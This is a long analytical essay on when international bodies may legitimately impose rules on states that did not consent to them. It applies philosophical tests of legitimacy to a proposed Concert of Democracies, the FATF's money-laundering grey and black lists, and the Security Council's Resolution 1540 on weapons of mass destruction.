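The regime would do nothing for people who live under a dictatorship, since only an elected government can sign. Rwanda's government in 1994 had not come to power in a free election, so the regime could not have covered the case that did most to discredit the Council. The consent may also be less free than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other states could make signing a condition for recognising a new country or admitting it to a valuable trade arrangement. A new country that needed both would have about as little choice as the weak democracies whose WTO membership they considered barely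 voluntary.

### State consent

If a state has only the obligations it has accepted, the precommitment contract passes the test of legitimacy and the Concert fails it, because the Concert's members could bind each other but their vote would give them no authority over other states. The principle protects all outsiders equally, whatever kind of government they have and however good the rule is.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as a test of legitimacy because it gives tyrannies a veto. The political theorist Johan Karlsson Schaffer thinks they attacked a straw man. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), he points out that a consent rule places real moral demands on states, since it forbids strong ones to impose institutions on weak ones. The United Nations might not exist without a commitment to consent. He adds that people can treat a state as a moral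 agent, and blame it for its abuses, without thinking that it deserves respect whatever it does.

This is a good defence of a consent rule, but it does not rule out an exception for a government that massacres its citizens.

### Fair terms for making treaties

The philosopher Thomas Christiano keeps the consent requirement but limits a state's freedom to refuse. *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) starts from consent because states are still by far the most important institutions through which ordinary people can hold power to account, so any say people have in international law must come mainly through their governments.

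He then changes the traditional doctrine in four ways:

- The consenting states must represent their people well.
- Experts may develop the details of a rule, as long as they pursue aims that states have set.
- Negotiations must treat the parties as equals.
- States may not simply decline to help with certain aims that he calls morally mandatory.

The mandatory aims are to ensure international security and a decent system of trade, protect people from widespread human rights violations, avoid environmental catastrophe and relieve severe poverty.

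A state that refuses a treaty serving one of these aims owes the others an adequate explanation. It may argue that the treaty would not work and that some alternative might be better, or that joining would impose a crushing or severely unfair burden. Reasonable people must be able to accept the explanation, even if it is incorrect. Christiano rules out explanations that contradict the vast majority of scientific opinion, and explanations from governments that want others to carry the whole burden. A state also may not hold out for its own favourite scheme if doing so would wreck one that advances everyone's aims. Other states may pressure a government that has no adequate explanation, and in some cases may coerce it.

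Fairness in negotiation is harder to define. Christiano argues that each side's bargaining power should match its stakes, meaning how far the decision could advance its legitimate interests. A larger population normally means larger stakes, but greater wealth does not. In actual bargaining, the side that needs an agreement least tends to have more power, because it can most easily walk away.

His main example is the founding of the World Trade Organization, where every country formally had a veto. Developing countries did not want new agreements on intellectual property and services. The United States and the European Community, which together produced about half of the world's GDP, threatened to leave the 1947 trade agreement and start a new version that included both. Developing countries accepted the whole package because they would otherwise have lost what some forty years of negotiation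 had won.

The Concert fails Christiano's test because the country it targeted would have had no part in any negotiation. He also distrusts majority voting among states, since it can impose laws that do not fit a society's own institutions. But protecting people from mass killing is a mandatory aim, and he would let states pressure a government that had refused a fairly negotiated scheme without good reason. This permission does not cover outsiders who were never asked, because they have not refused anything.

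Christiano does not say who should judge whether an explanation is adequate. If the club judges, it will have a stake in the verdict, as Rawls's well-ordered peoples do.

### Being subject to a rule and being affected by it

Many democratic theorists start from individuals instead of states. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to a rule should have a say in making it. The rival all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they have to obey it. If the Concert sent troops into a country, its residents would be subject to the troops' orders, while people across the border who had to house refugees would only be affected.

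The all-subjected and all-affected principles both condemn a club that governs outsiders without hearing them, but under each it is hard to determine who is entitled to a say. A condition on market access does not legally bind a foreign exporter, yet a firm with no other buyer has to meet it. If only legal duties make someone "subject" to a rule, a club can avoid the all-subjected principle by using trade conditions instead of laws. The all-affected principle covers such cases but is hard to limit, since most large decisions have some effect abroad. Listing the voters in advance is also hard, because who is affected depends partly on what they decide.

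Giving a dictator a seat would satisfy neither principle, because the right to a say belongs to the people. Some theorists therefore conclude that the world needs an elected global parliament. Buchanan and Keohane reply that no worldwide political community exists for it to represent. In their view, an institution can currently be legitimate even if some of the people it affects have no part even in evaluating its goals.

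The philosopher David Lefkowitz finds a gap in the argument for a parliament. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), he argues that people must submit to common rules only if they cannot otherwise treat each other justly. Two countries that can avoid harming each other's basic interests by limiting their dealings may choose whether to have common rules. He thinks the rules every state must accept today are mostly traditional ones, such as the bans on aggressive war and on intervention in other states' affairs, along with responsibility for cross-border pollution. His view supports a club that wants to stop its neighbours from exporting harm, but it poses a difficulty for the Concert, which would exist partly to intervene.

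One compromise is to give people a say in proportion to their stakes. The philosopher Laura Valentini argues that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than residents of the United Kingdom. Lefkowitz answers that Bangladeshis may want a lower limit on warming, but that in the long run both peoples have an equal interest in where the limit is set. This answer seems inadequate, because a country that could lose much of its farmland within decades has more to lose from a bad decision than one with time and money to adapt.

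### When good results are enough

Under an instrumental theory, an institution's legitimacy depends on what it achieves. Lefkowitz relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate for a particular person under two conditions. First, the person must be more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following the authority than by relying on their own judgment. Second, getting the answer right on the matter in question must be more important than deciding for oneself. A simple example would be a patient's duty to follow a competent pharmacist's dosage instructions.

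Lefkowitz applies this to international law. Officials generally know little about people in other countries and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. A rule can correct some of that bias even if its makers were not elected and did not reach a free and fair agreement. When it does, governments have a duty to follow it, even if they had no vote on it and, in some cases, even if they think it is mistaken.

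Christiano objects that good outcomes may give people a reason to go along with an institution, but not a duty to obey when they disagree with it. He points out that people under a brutal regime may do best by complying, even though the regime plainly has no legitimate authority. Lefkowitz replies that the duty is owed to the people whom obedience would protect, not to the institution. He also says that subjects need evidence that an authority is trying to act justly. Without that evidence, people who disobey are unlikely to be at fault, even if the authority is right.

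Whether the Concert passes these tests depends on the facts. Its voting officials would have the bias toward their own citizens that Lefkowitz describes. They would surely judge better than a government committing genocide, but that is much less certain in a civil war where both sides commit atrocities. A new institution also has no record for outsiders to examine. Outsiders can appeal to Raz's second condition as well, because many peoples would rather govern themselves with some mistakes than have foreigners govern them well.

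### The complex standard

Lefkowitz takes his account of the necessary evidence from the 2006 paper in which Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard. They designed it for a world that has no global democracy and disagrees about what justice requires. It combines these elements:

| Element | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution |
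| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals |
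| Reliable information | It gives states the accurate information they need to coordinate |
| Narrow transparency | Those who hold it to account get information they can use, at reasonable cost |
| Broad transparency and revision | It justifies its main policies publicly, and critics can contest its goals and who holds it to account |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent groups check the information and explain it to others |

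An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the moral, benefit and integrity criteria it meets and the better it meets them. It can fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme is an example of an integrity failure. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The most damaging charge was that UN oversight bodies had not followed their own accountability procedures.

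The information criteria matter most to outsiders, who usually cannot see how an institution works. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They also warn that accountability does not help if an institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

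In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane apply the standard to the Security Council. It negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and the permanent members face few consequences for using their vetoes, but careful studies find that UN peacekeeping works. They conclude that the Council is legitimate but has no exclusive right to authorise intervention. If an institution keeps failing at one of its main tasks, obstructs others and is unlikely to reform, they think others may try to build a better one, provided the attempt has a reasonable chance of success and an acceptably low risk.

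Under this standard, an outsider can have reason to obey a club in which it has no vote, provided the club respects basic rights and opens itself to the outsider's criticism. Karlsson Schaffer doubts that openness is enough, because he thinks Buchanan and Keohane mistake political conflicts for gaps in knowledge. A body that prevented irregular migration might benefit governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the people who wanted to migrate. Better information would not settle whose benefit should count. This is a serious problem for a club's claims about outsiders, because the club can call a rule beneficial by counting only its own members' gains.

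### Special weight for democracies

Buchanan and Keohane give democratic consent special weight because imposing rules on a democracy without its agreement seems to violate its people's right to govern themselves, whereas overriding a dictator's refusal does not. They therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies continue to consent to it. But no single democracy has a veto. Switzerland's long absence from the UN did not make the UN illegitimate, and a democracy fighting an unjust war cannot discredit an institution set up to restrain it.

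They do not think democratic consent is sufficient either. They point out that weak democracies face pressure to join and that ordinary voters have very little influence by the time a global body acts. Democracies also tend to be richer than other states, so a body that answers only to them may neglect the world's poorest people.

Karlsson Schaffer asks why consent should still be necessary if it is so often involuntary and so remote from voters. A fairly good answer is that these objections make a democracy's agreement weaker evidence, but not its refusal. If a small democracy refuses despite heavy pressure to agree, that is strong evidence of a real complaint. His question of whether India and Iceland should count the same is harder. Buchanan and Keohane don't say, so their standard gives no clear result for a league that most small democracies support and India opposes.

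The international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit is a prominent critic of giving liberal democracies special rights to use force. The case against such rights can be built on how democracies behave, what authority they have over others, and what unequal rights would do to international order.

Democracies have fought unjust wars and have strong reasons to undervalue foreign lives. The proposers can reply that their reforms only have to improve on a Security Council that any permanent member can block. They can also argue that questioning before an intervention and an independent inquiry afterwards would catch some of the worst decisions. Those checks would work only if members were willing to embarrass an ally.

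Even if democracies judge better, good judgment alone does not confer authority. A careful driver has no right to confiscate a neighbour's car keys. The proposers' best answer is that the Concert needs only permission to stop mass killing, not a general right to rule. Victims have a claim to rescue that their government cannot cancel by objecting. This answer is convincing in cases of genocide, but it does not establish that outsiders have a duty to obey the Concert on anything else.

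Unequal rights could also weaken the principle of sovereign equality, which gives smaller states some protection from larger ones, and could push excluded powers into a rival alliance. Defenders of the Concert have no good reply, and Buchanan and Keohane rejected it largely for these reasons. Their own regime is less vulnerable to these objections because it requires the protected state's consent and lets the Security Council void the contract. Special rights are therefore easiest to defend in the proposal that gives democracies the least power over outsiders.

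### Thirty states write a rule for forty

An invented example shows how far the tests' results differ. Suppose thirty states, most of them democracies, adopt a safety rule requiring laboratories that study dangerous viruses to hold a licence and admit inspectors. The thirty refuse to sell laboratory equipment to any country that does not enforce the rule, including ten that had no part in writing it.

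Four of the ten states are democracies that the club did not invite, and three are dictatorships that it judged unfit. The other three are democracies that turned down an invitation to negotiate on fair terms. Two wanted to save money and rely on everyone else's caution. The third is poor and says inspections would consume much of its health budget. Suppose also that the rule halves the number of dangerous leaks.

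| Test | Four uninvited democracies | Three dictatorships | Two free riders | One poor democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Christiano | No duty until the club negotiates with them | The same, though their rulers' consent would count for less | The club may press them to join | Free to refuse if the cost really is crushing |
| All-subjected | Their people should have had a say | The same, and a seat for the ruler would not provide it | They had the chance of a say | It had the chance of a say |
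| All-affected | Their people should have had a say, like everyone a leak could reach | The same | They had the chance, but others a leak could reach did not | The same |
| Instrumental | Should comply | Should comply | Should comply | Depends on whether inspections save more lives than the health spending they replace |
| Complex standard | A strong complaint, but no veto | Entitled to basic rights and information, but not a vote | Should comply if the club meets the other criteria | The same, with a chance to contest the terms |

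State consent is the only test that clearly protects the free riders, and it protects them only from a legal duty. The thirty can still refuse to sell them equipment unless a trade agreement forbids it. Christiano can distinguish the free riders from the poor democracy only if laboratory safety serves one of his mandatory aims. The most likely aim is international security, since a leaked virus can cross any border.

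Small changes in the facts would change some verdicts but not others. Suppose one of the uninvited democracies already has stricter rules, and its laboratories leak less often than the club's. Under Raz's account, that country would be exempt, but its neighbours would still have to comply. Or suppose the club keeps its inspection reports secret. The rule still halves the number of leaks, so Raz's first condition may hold, but outsiders have lost their evidence for it. Under the complex standard, the club would be presumed illegitimate.

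Inviting the four democracies would answer their complaints under Christiano's test, the all-subjected principle and the complex standard, although the consent test would still require their signatures. But the larger group might agree only on a weaker rule that prevented a third of the leaks instead of half. A defender of the instrumental view would then prefer the original rule and leave the four outside, unless countries were more likely to obey a rule they had helped to write.

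## The Financial Action Task Force and its blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 states and territories have committed to following these standards, but only the FATF's 40 members set them. Some proposals for governing AI use the FATF as a model.

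The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the FATF at its 1989 summit. The FATF began with 16 high-income members, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a briefing from a security-policy centre in Geneva. By December 2026 it listed 38 member jurisdictions, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia (FATF, 2026). The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council bring the total to 40 (Digital Watch, *Financial Action Task Force*). Russia is still on the list, but the FATF suspended it on 24 February 2023, one year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. South Africa is the only African member.

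The FATF's membership policy requires new members to be strategically important, which depends largely on the size of their economy and banks. Most small countries could not join however well they followed the FATF's rules, so their absence has more to do with the membership criteria than with their own choice.

### From recommendation to domestic law

The standards consist of 40 Recommendations. Among other things, a country should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, and should require banks to find out who really owns an account and to report suspicious transactions. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and jewellers have similar duties. Nobody claims that the Recommendations bind states in international law, so the treaty rule on third states does not apply. In members and non-members alike, parliaments pass the laws, regulators supervise the banks, and bank employees check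 the customers, all at the country's own expense.

Roughly every ten years, a team of experts visits each country to carry out a mutual evaluation, which grades laws and results separately. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on Canada's latest evaluation, explains that evaluators grade technical compliance by checking whether the country has the laws and powers that the Recommendations require. For effectiveness, they rate 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. Canada got six substantial ratings and five moderate ones, which kept it off the grey list even though the evaluators wanted more prosecutions.

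A country that does badly enough in its evaluation goes to a review group. In the round that produced most of the current grey list, low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes were enough. If the country does not catch up during an observation period, a regional panel drafts an action plan in consultation with it and meets its officials three times a year, according to a leaflet from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). The country stays on the grey list until it completes the plan and inspectors confirm this on a visit.

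The June 2026 edition of the FATF's *grey list* (2026) sets out a nine-part plan for Iraq. Iraq is to prosecute more money laundering cases, review the sentences its courts give for them, and write a legal framework for businesses that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies.

The blacklist is for countries with more serious failings. In *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the FATF "calls on all members and urges all jurisdictions" to apply extra checks to dealings with them. The two verbs mark a difference in status between members and outsiders, much as the International Court of Justice used softer words for non-members in the Namibia case. In the worst cases, the FATF asks for countermeasures, under which governments make their banks restrict or end transactions with the country.

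The FATF last changed its lists on 30 October 2026. It removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no countries, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

| List | What the FATF asks of others | On the list in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Restrict or end transactions | Iran, North Korea |
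| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Apply extra checks in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Grey list | Take the listing into account when assessing risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen |

None of these 21 is an FATF member in its own right, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is. Members can also be listed. South Africa and Türkiye were both on the grey list in early 2023.

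### Why banks take notice

A bank in a small country usually needs a correspondent to make dollar payments. This is a large foreign bank that holds an account for it and passes its payments on. When the small country appears on an FATF list, the correspondent's compliance staff have to reconsider the risk. They can ask for more paperwork, charge more, or close the account. Closing it can be the cheapest choice, because the account may earn very little and regulators may fine the correspondent heavily if it misses a launderer. Importers and families who depend on money from relatives abroad then have trouble sending or receiving payments. In theory, governments comply with the standard to avoid this, even though it has no legal force.

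The FATF does not call for extra checks when it puts a country on its grey list, and it tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customer, a practice known as de-risking. The National Law Review points out that US banks' obligations come from domestic law, and that a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country.

Non-member states also help apply the lists to each other. The Bahamas is not an FATF member and was on the FATF's first list in 2000. Yet in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged the firms it licenses to consider the June grey list when assessing business relationships.

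### The list of non-cooperative countries, 2000 to 2006

For its first decade the FATF relied on peer review and persuasion, and its members explicitly rejected blacklists. They changed course in 2000, when they published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". The criteria included excessive bank secrecy, the lack of a system for reporting suspicious transactions, and obstacles to foreign investigators.

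In 2000 and 2001 the FATF reviewed 47 jurisdictions and blacklisted 23, none of which was a FATF member. It named 15 in June 2000, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight in 2001, including Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia, Nigeria and Ukraine.

The FATF disciplined members differently from non-members. In February 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria, which still let savers hold anonymous passbooks, and Austria abolished them. Austria had been present when the other members discussed the matter, and it stood to lose its seat. Because non-members had no seat to lose, the FATF targeted their access to foreign banks.

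Most of the listed governments gave way. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama came off the list within a year. Russia came off in October 2002 and joined the FATF the following June. Its quick move from target to rule-maker recalls Japan's under the standard of civilisation. Of the holdouts, the FATF called for countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. The FATF removed Myanmar, the last country on the list, in October 2006. Myanmar went back on the blacklist in October 2022, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026).

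All 23 jurisdictions on the first list changed their rules enough to get off it, so by that measure the list succeeded completely. It was not widely seen as legitimate, however. A contributor to IFC Review's *The Big Debate* compared it with a list of tax havens from the same years and concluded that a blacklist can work even if people think it illegitimate, provided that it comes with a threat of painful sanctions and an accusation of something shameful.

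### The effect on capital and on laws

The political scientist J. C. Sharman offered an early explanation of why governments comply. Using interviews, press reports, official documents and figures from Austria, Switzerland and seven tax havens, he argued in 2009 that blacklisting is a kind of speech act, because naming a country in itself damages its reputation among investors. He argued that governments reform because capital leaves or because they expect it to. His evidence comes from nine places that depend heavily on foreign money, so it may not apply to Nigeria or Vietnam.

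The best-known statistical test of the blacklist's effects is the political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). It found that banks move money out of listed countries, as measured by cross-border bank liabilities. It also found that listed countries are more likely to make terrorist financing a crime, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws.

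The second finding is more reliable than the first, which Case-Ruchala and Nance disputed in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021). In later work, they repeated Morse's analysis with more complete data on listings, comparing each country with itself before and after listing and accounting for shocks that hit every country in the same year. They found no statistically significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

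Case-Ruchala and Nance then looked at how banks make decisions and found two likely reasons why a listing does not seem to drive investors away. Banks have to check clients against dozens of lists, some of which conflict, so the FATF's is one signal among many. Banks also buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, and these are far more informative than a country's name. Governments still act as if a listing will drive investors away. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", a belief that survives because the procedure behind it looks so technical.

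Other studies have found that grey-listing reduces payments and capital from abroad. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016), used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (2021), applied machine learning to data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with declines in direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows.

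These results are hard to reconcile, though they may differ partly because the teams measured different things. A bank can process fewer payments from a country without changing how much money it holds there. The IMF estimate looks too large to be caused by listing alone. Grey-listed countries tend to have weak institutions, and several have been at war, which drives capital away even without a listing. Statistical controls remove only some of that effect. The studies that found no effect could easily have missed a moderate one, because data on investment flows to poor countries are so noisy. Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest cost that varies a great deal between countries.

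The evidence on laws is less divided. By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had since made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Some of the 85 would have reformed anyway, but it is unlikely that so many would have followed the FATF's specifications.

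If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments reform because they fear the consequences of being listed, and that fear could fade. A finance minister who sees a grey-listed neighbour borrow as cheaply as before has less reason to hurry. Vietnam may be an example. It has been on the grey list since 2023 and its action plan is overdue. In October 2026 the FATF warned that it would consider further steps if it saw no tangible improvement by February 2027.

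### Passing laws and reducing crime

None of these studies measures crime. A country can pass a law against terrorist financing to leave the grey list and then never use it. The FATF added effectiveness ratings in 2013 for this reason, and they show a wide gap between having laws and using them. In a 2022 review of its results, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had substantial trouble using them. At a press conference in October 2026, the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

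Even a high rating measures the activity of officials, such as investigations opened and assets seized, rather than how much money criminals launder, which nobody knows well. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's report on a summit of officials, banks and charities, says that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year while recorded confiscations stay small, and that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". The people who wrote it work in the system and would presumably like to report better results.

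Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested compliance directly in an experiment reported in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. The FATF expects such firms to establish who their customers are, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which the first blacklist had singled out, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

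On Raz's theory, a state with no vote in the FATF could still have a duty to follow the Recommendations if doing so served justice better than following its own judgment. That is plausible for the duty to criminalise terrorist financing. For the full set of 40, the FATF would need evidence that they reduce crime by enough to justify the burden on a poor country with few trained investigators, and it does not have that evidence. Its defenders can reply that prevention is always hard to measure, and that launderers would exploit any country that opted out. The risk of exploitation is a good reason for some common minimum, but a much weaker reason for telling Haiti to supervise its jewellers and estate agents during a security crisis.

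### Complaints from outsiders and the FATF's answers

Critics of the first list complained that rich countries had written rules for everyone, applied the public penalty only to non-members, and judged the results themselves. The IMF and the World Bank, where the listed countries did have votes, were also uneasy because their own work with governments is supposed to be cooperative and uniform. In 2002, the two institutions agreed to assess countries against the FATF's standards, and in return the FATF stopped adding names under the old procedure. The replacement process applies the same criteria to members and non-members.

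Regional bodies are the oldest and most substantial remedy for exclusion. The first, for the Caribbean, dates from the early 1990s, and there are now nine. Their members evaluate each other using the FATF's methods, so a country's assessors often come from neighbours with similar problems. The bodies are associate members of the FATF and take part in its meetings, but they do not control its listing decisions. Moneyval, the European body for countries outside the FATF, adopted its evaluation of Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2024, and the FATF decided to grey-list the country in June 2026.

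A second complaint was that the FATF's standards harmed people who had nothing to do with money laundering. Banks had closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms, and some governments had used a Recommendation on charities as an excuse to harass their critics. The FATF began a project on unintended consequences in 2021 and narrowed that Recommendation in 2023. It later revised another to encourage simpler checks for low-risk customers, and in June 2026 it rewrote its sanctions rule to protect humanitarian aid, according to FATF (2026).

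These changes are worthwhile, but they conflict with how the lists are meant to work. If listing persuades governments because banks reduce their business in listed countries, the pressure depends on some harm to ordinary customers. The FATF cannot easily prevent that harm without weakening the threat.

The FATF has also eased its scrutiny of the poorest countries somewhat. Under criteria announced in October 2024, it gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and others whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It no longer prioritizes countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives those it does review up to two years to improve before it decides whether to list them. The criteria apply only to the new round of evaluations, so they did not help Laos and Nepal, which were both classed as least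 developed when they went on the grey list in February 2025. In October 2026 the FATF agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that these countries can tackle the most useful reforms first, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

This answer best fits Christiano's view that a state may refuse a crushing burden. The poor countries did not have to argue for the exemption one by one, but they did not negotiate it either, and the members who granted it can withdraw it.

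The FATF's latest response has been to give more countries a voice. Since 2024 it has invited a few members of regional bodies, chosen from regions where the FATF has few members, to attend its meetings for a year in their own right. Jamaica and Nigeria joined Kenya as guests in October 2025, when Kenya was on the grey list, so a listed country could speak in the body that had listed it. In June 2026 the FATF also set up a Global Strategy Group, a purely consultative group in which the chairs of the nine regional bodies advise its president.

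Under Buchanan and Keohane's complex standard, the FATF earns substantial credit for publishing its evaluations, explaining its listings country by country, and changing its rules in response to criticism, which is more than the Security Council does. It falls well short of the all-subjected principle because only members make decisions, although guests can argue their case. Namibia left the grey list in June 2026 and took up a guest seat in October, along with Barbados and Thailand, according to The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative* (2026). Its seat lasts a year, after which it will again follow the Recommendations without one.

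## Weapons rules: Resolution 1540 and the supplier groups

The Financial Action Task Force's Recommendations are not legally binding, and governments follow them largely because they fear what foreign banks might do. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have bound outsiders in two other ways. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to pass certain laws. Since the 1970s, groups of exporting countries have also agreed on what they will sell and to whom, and have asked other countries to follow the same rules without giving them a vote. India protested against the Council's order, and has spent the past decade trying to join the main group of nuclear exporters.

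### An order to every state

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes the same three main duties on a country with no weapons of mass destruction and no nuclear industry as on the United States. States must not help terrorists or other non-state actors to obtain such weapons or the means of delivering them. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid these groups to make, acquire or use the weapons. They must also control the relevant materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

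These duties take a lot of work. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) reports that the committee monitoring them listed 64,076 possible measures in its 2016 review. That comes to 332 for each UN member.

The precedent was Resolution 1373, which the Council passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. In the 1990s the Council had set up criminal tribunals, drawn borders and administered territories. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that these measures all responded to particular conflicts, whereas Resolution 1373 created general obligations for all states. The difference is considerable for a state with no vote, because the duty to pass counter-terrorism laws had no end date and fell even on states that had done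 nothing to prompt it. The embargo on Iraq, by contrast, was a response to something Iraq had done.

The argument for acting through the Council again in 2004 was mainly about speed. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other parties renounce them in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, a bargain that some proposed AI treaties imitate. The NPT and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons deal mainly with governments, but investigators had just exposed a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's bomb. A new treaty on private traffickers might have taken years, and the states that most needed it might not have signed.

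President George W. Bush called for a resolution in September 2003. According to Arms Control Today, an American journal, his government spent almost three months on a draft and three more persuading the other four permanent members. The ten elected members had one month to consider the draft. American officials wanted to finish in April because Pakistan was due to take over the Council's presidency in May.

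### The debate of April 2004

Six countries outside the Security Council asked for a public debate before the vote. One of them was Switzerland, which had joined the UN less than two years earlier. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the Council's president limited each to four minutes, according to the record of the Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

The Philippine ambassador, whose country held an elected seat, spoke first. He said his country had no such weapons to spread, yet would have the same obligations as countries that did. "Those who are bound should be heard," he said, a view close to the all-subjected principle. New Zealand warned against any impression that a small group was drafting laws for everyone else. But it also welcomed the resolution's restraint on states that had deliberately stayed out of the weapons treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel had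 never signed the NPT, so for New Zealand it was partly an advantage that the resolution could bind states without their consent.

Pakistan, another elected member, asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws to sovereign parliaments. It argued that five states with both nuclear weapons and vetoes were badly placed to oversee non-proliferation. It also denied that the threat from terrorists was imminent enough to justify using Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose sanctions and authorise force. India, which had no seat on the Council, accepted that the matter was urgent but objected to the Council both defining the rules and monitoring them. Its ambassador asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Iran's representative said in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter had not made the Council a "global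 legislature".

States also disagreed over the more technical question of which materials they would have to control. South Africa wanted definite lists, because hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics all use substances that could also go into weapons. It suggested using the lists that the exporters' groups already had. Pakistan had already objected that the lists of closed groups could not automatically bind states outside them. Officials need a list to know what to stop at the border, but a UN order adopting the exporters' lists would make a closed group's rules binding on every state.

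The final text defines the materials as those covered by relevant treaties and "arrangements", or by national control lists. States may therefore write their own lists, but copying an existing one is much easier, so the resolution probably spread the exporters' rules further without making them compulsory.

Britain answered the general complaint by saying that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. The sponsors also promised that the resolution did not authorise force and that any enforcement would need a new decision. Some objections led to changes, which Pakistan's ambassador described at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

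| Objection | What the sponsors changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The Council should not write national laws | Each state chooses its own laws, under its own procedures | The duty to have effective laws |
| States might have to follow treaties they never signed | References to treaty duties cover only the parties | The new duties, which apply to all |
| The Council might punish past conduct | The word "henceforth" makes clear that the resolution is not retroactive | Nothing |
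| The monitoring committee might harass states | A narrower task and a limit of two years | Only Council members sit on it |
| Chapter VII might open the way to force | The binding duties stand together in the first paragraphs | The reference to Chapter VII |
| The nuclear powers were ignoring disarmament | The preamble acknowledges disarmament obligations | No new duty to disarm |

All fifteen members, including Pakistan, voted in favour on 28 April, and the Philippines had become a co-sponsor. India generally supported the resolution but stated in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) that it would not accept outside norms that conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty.

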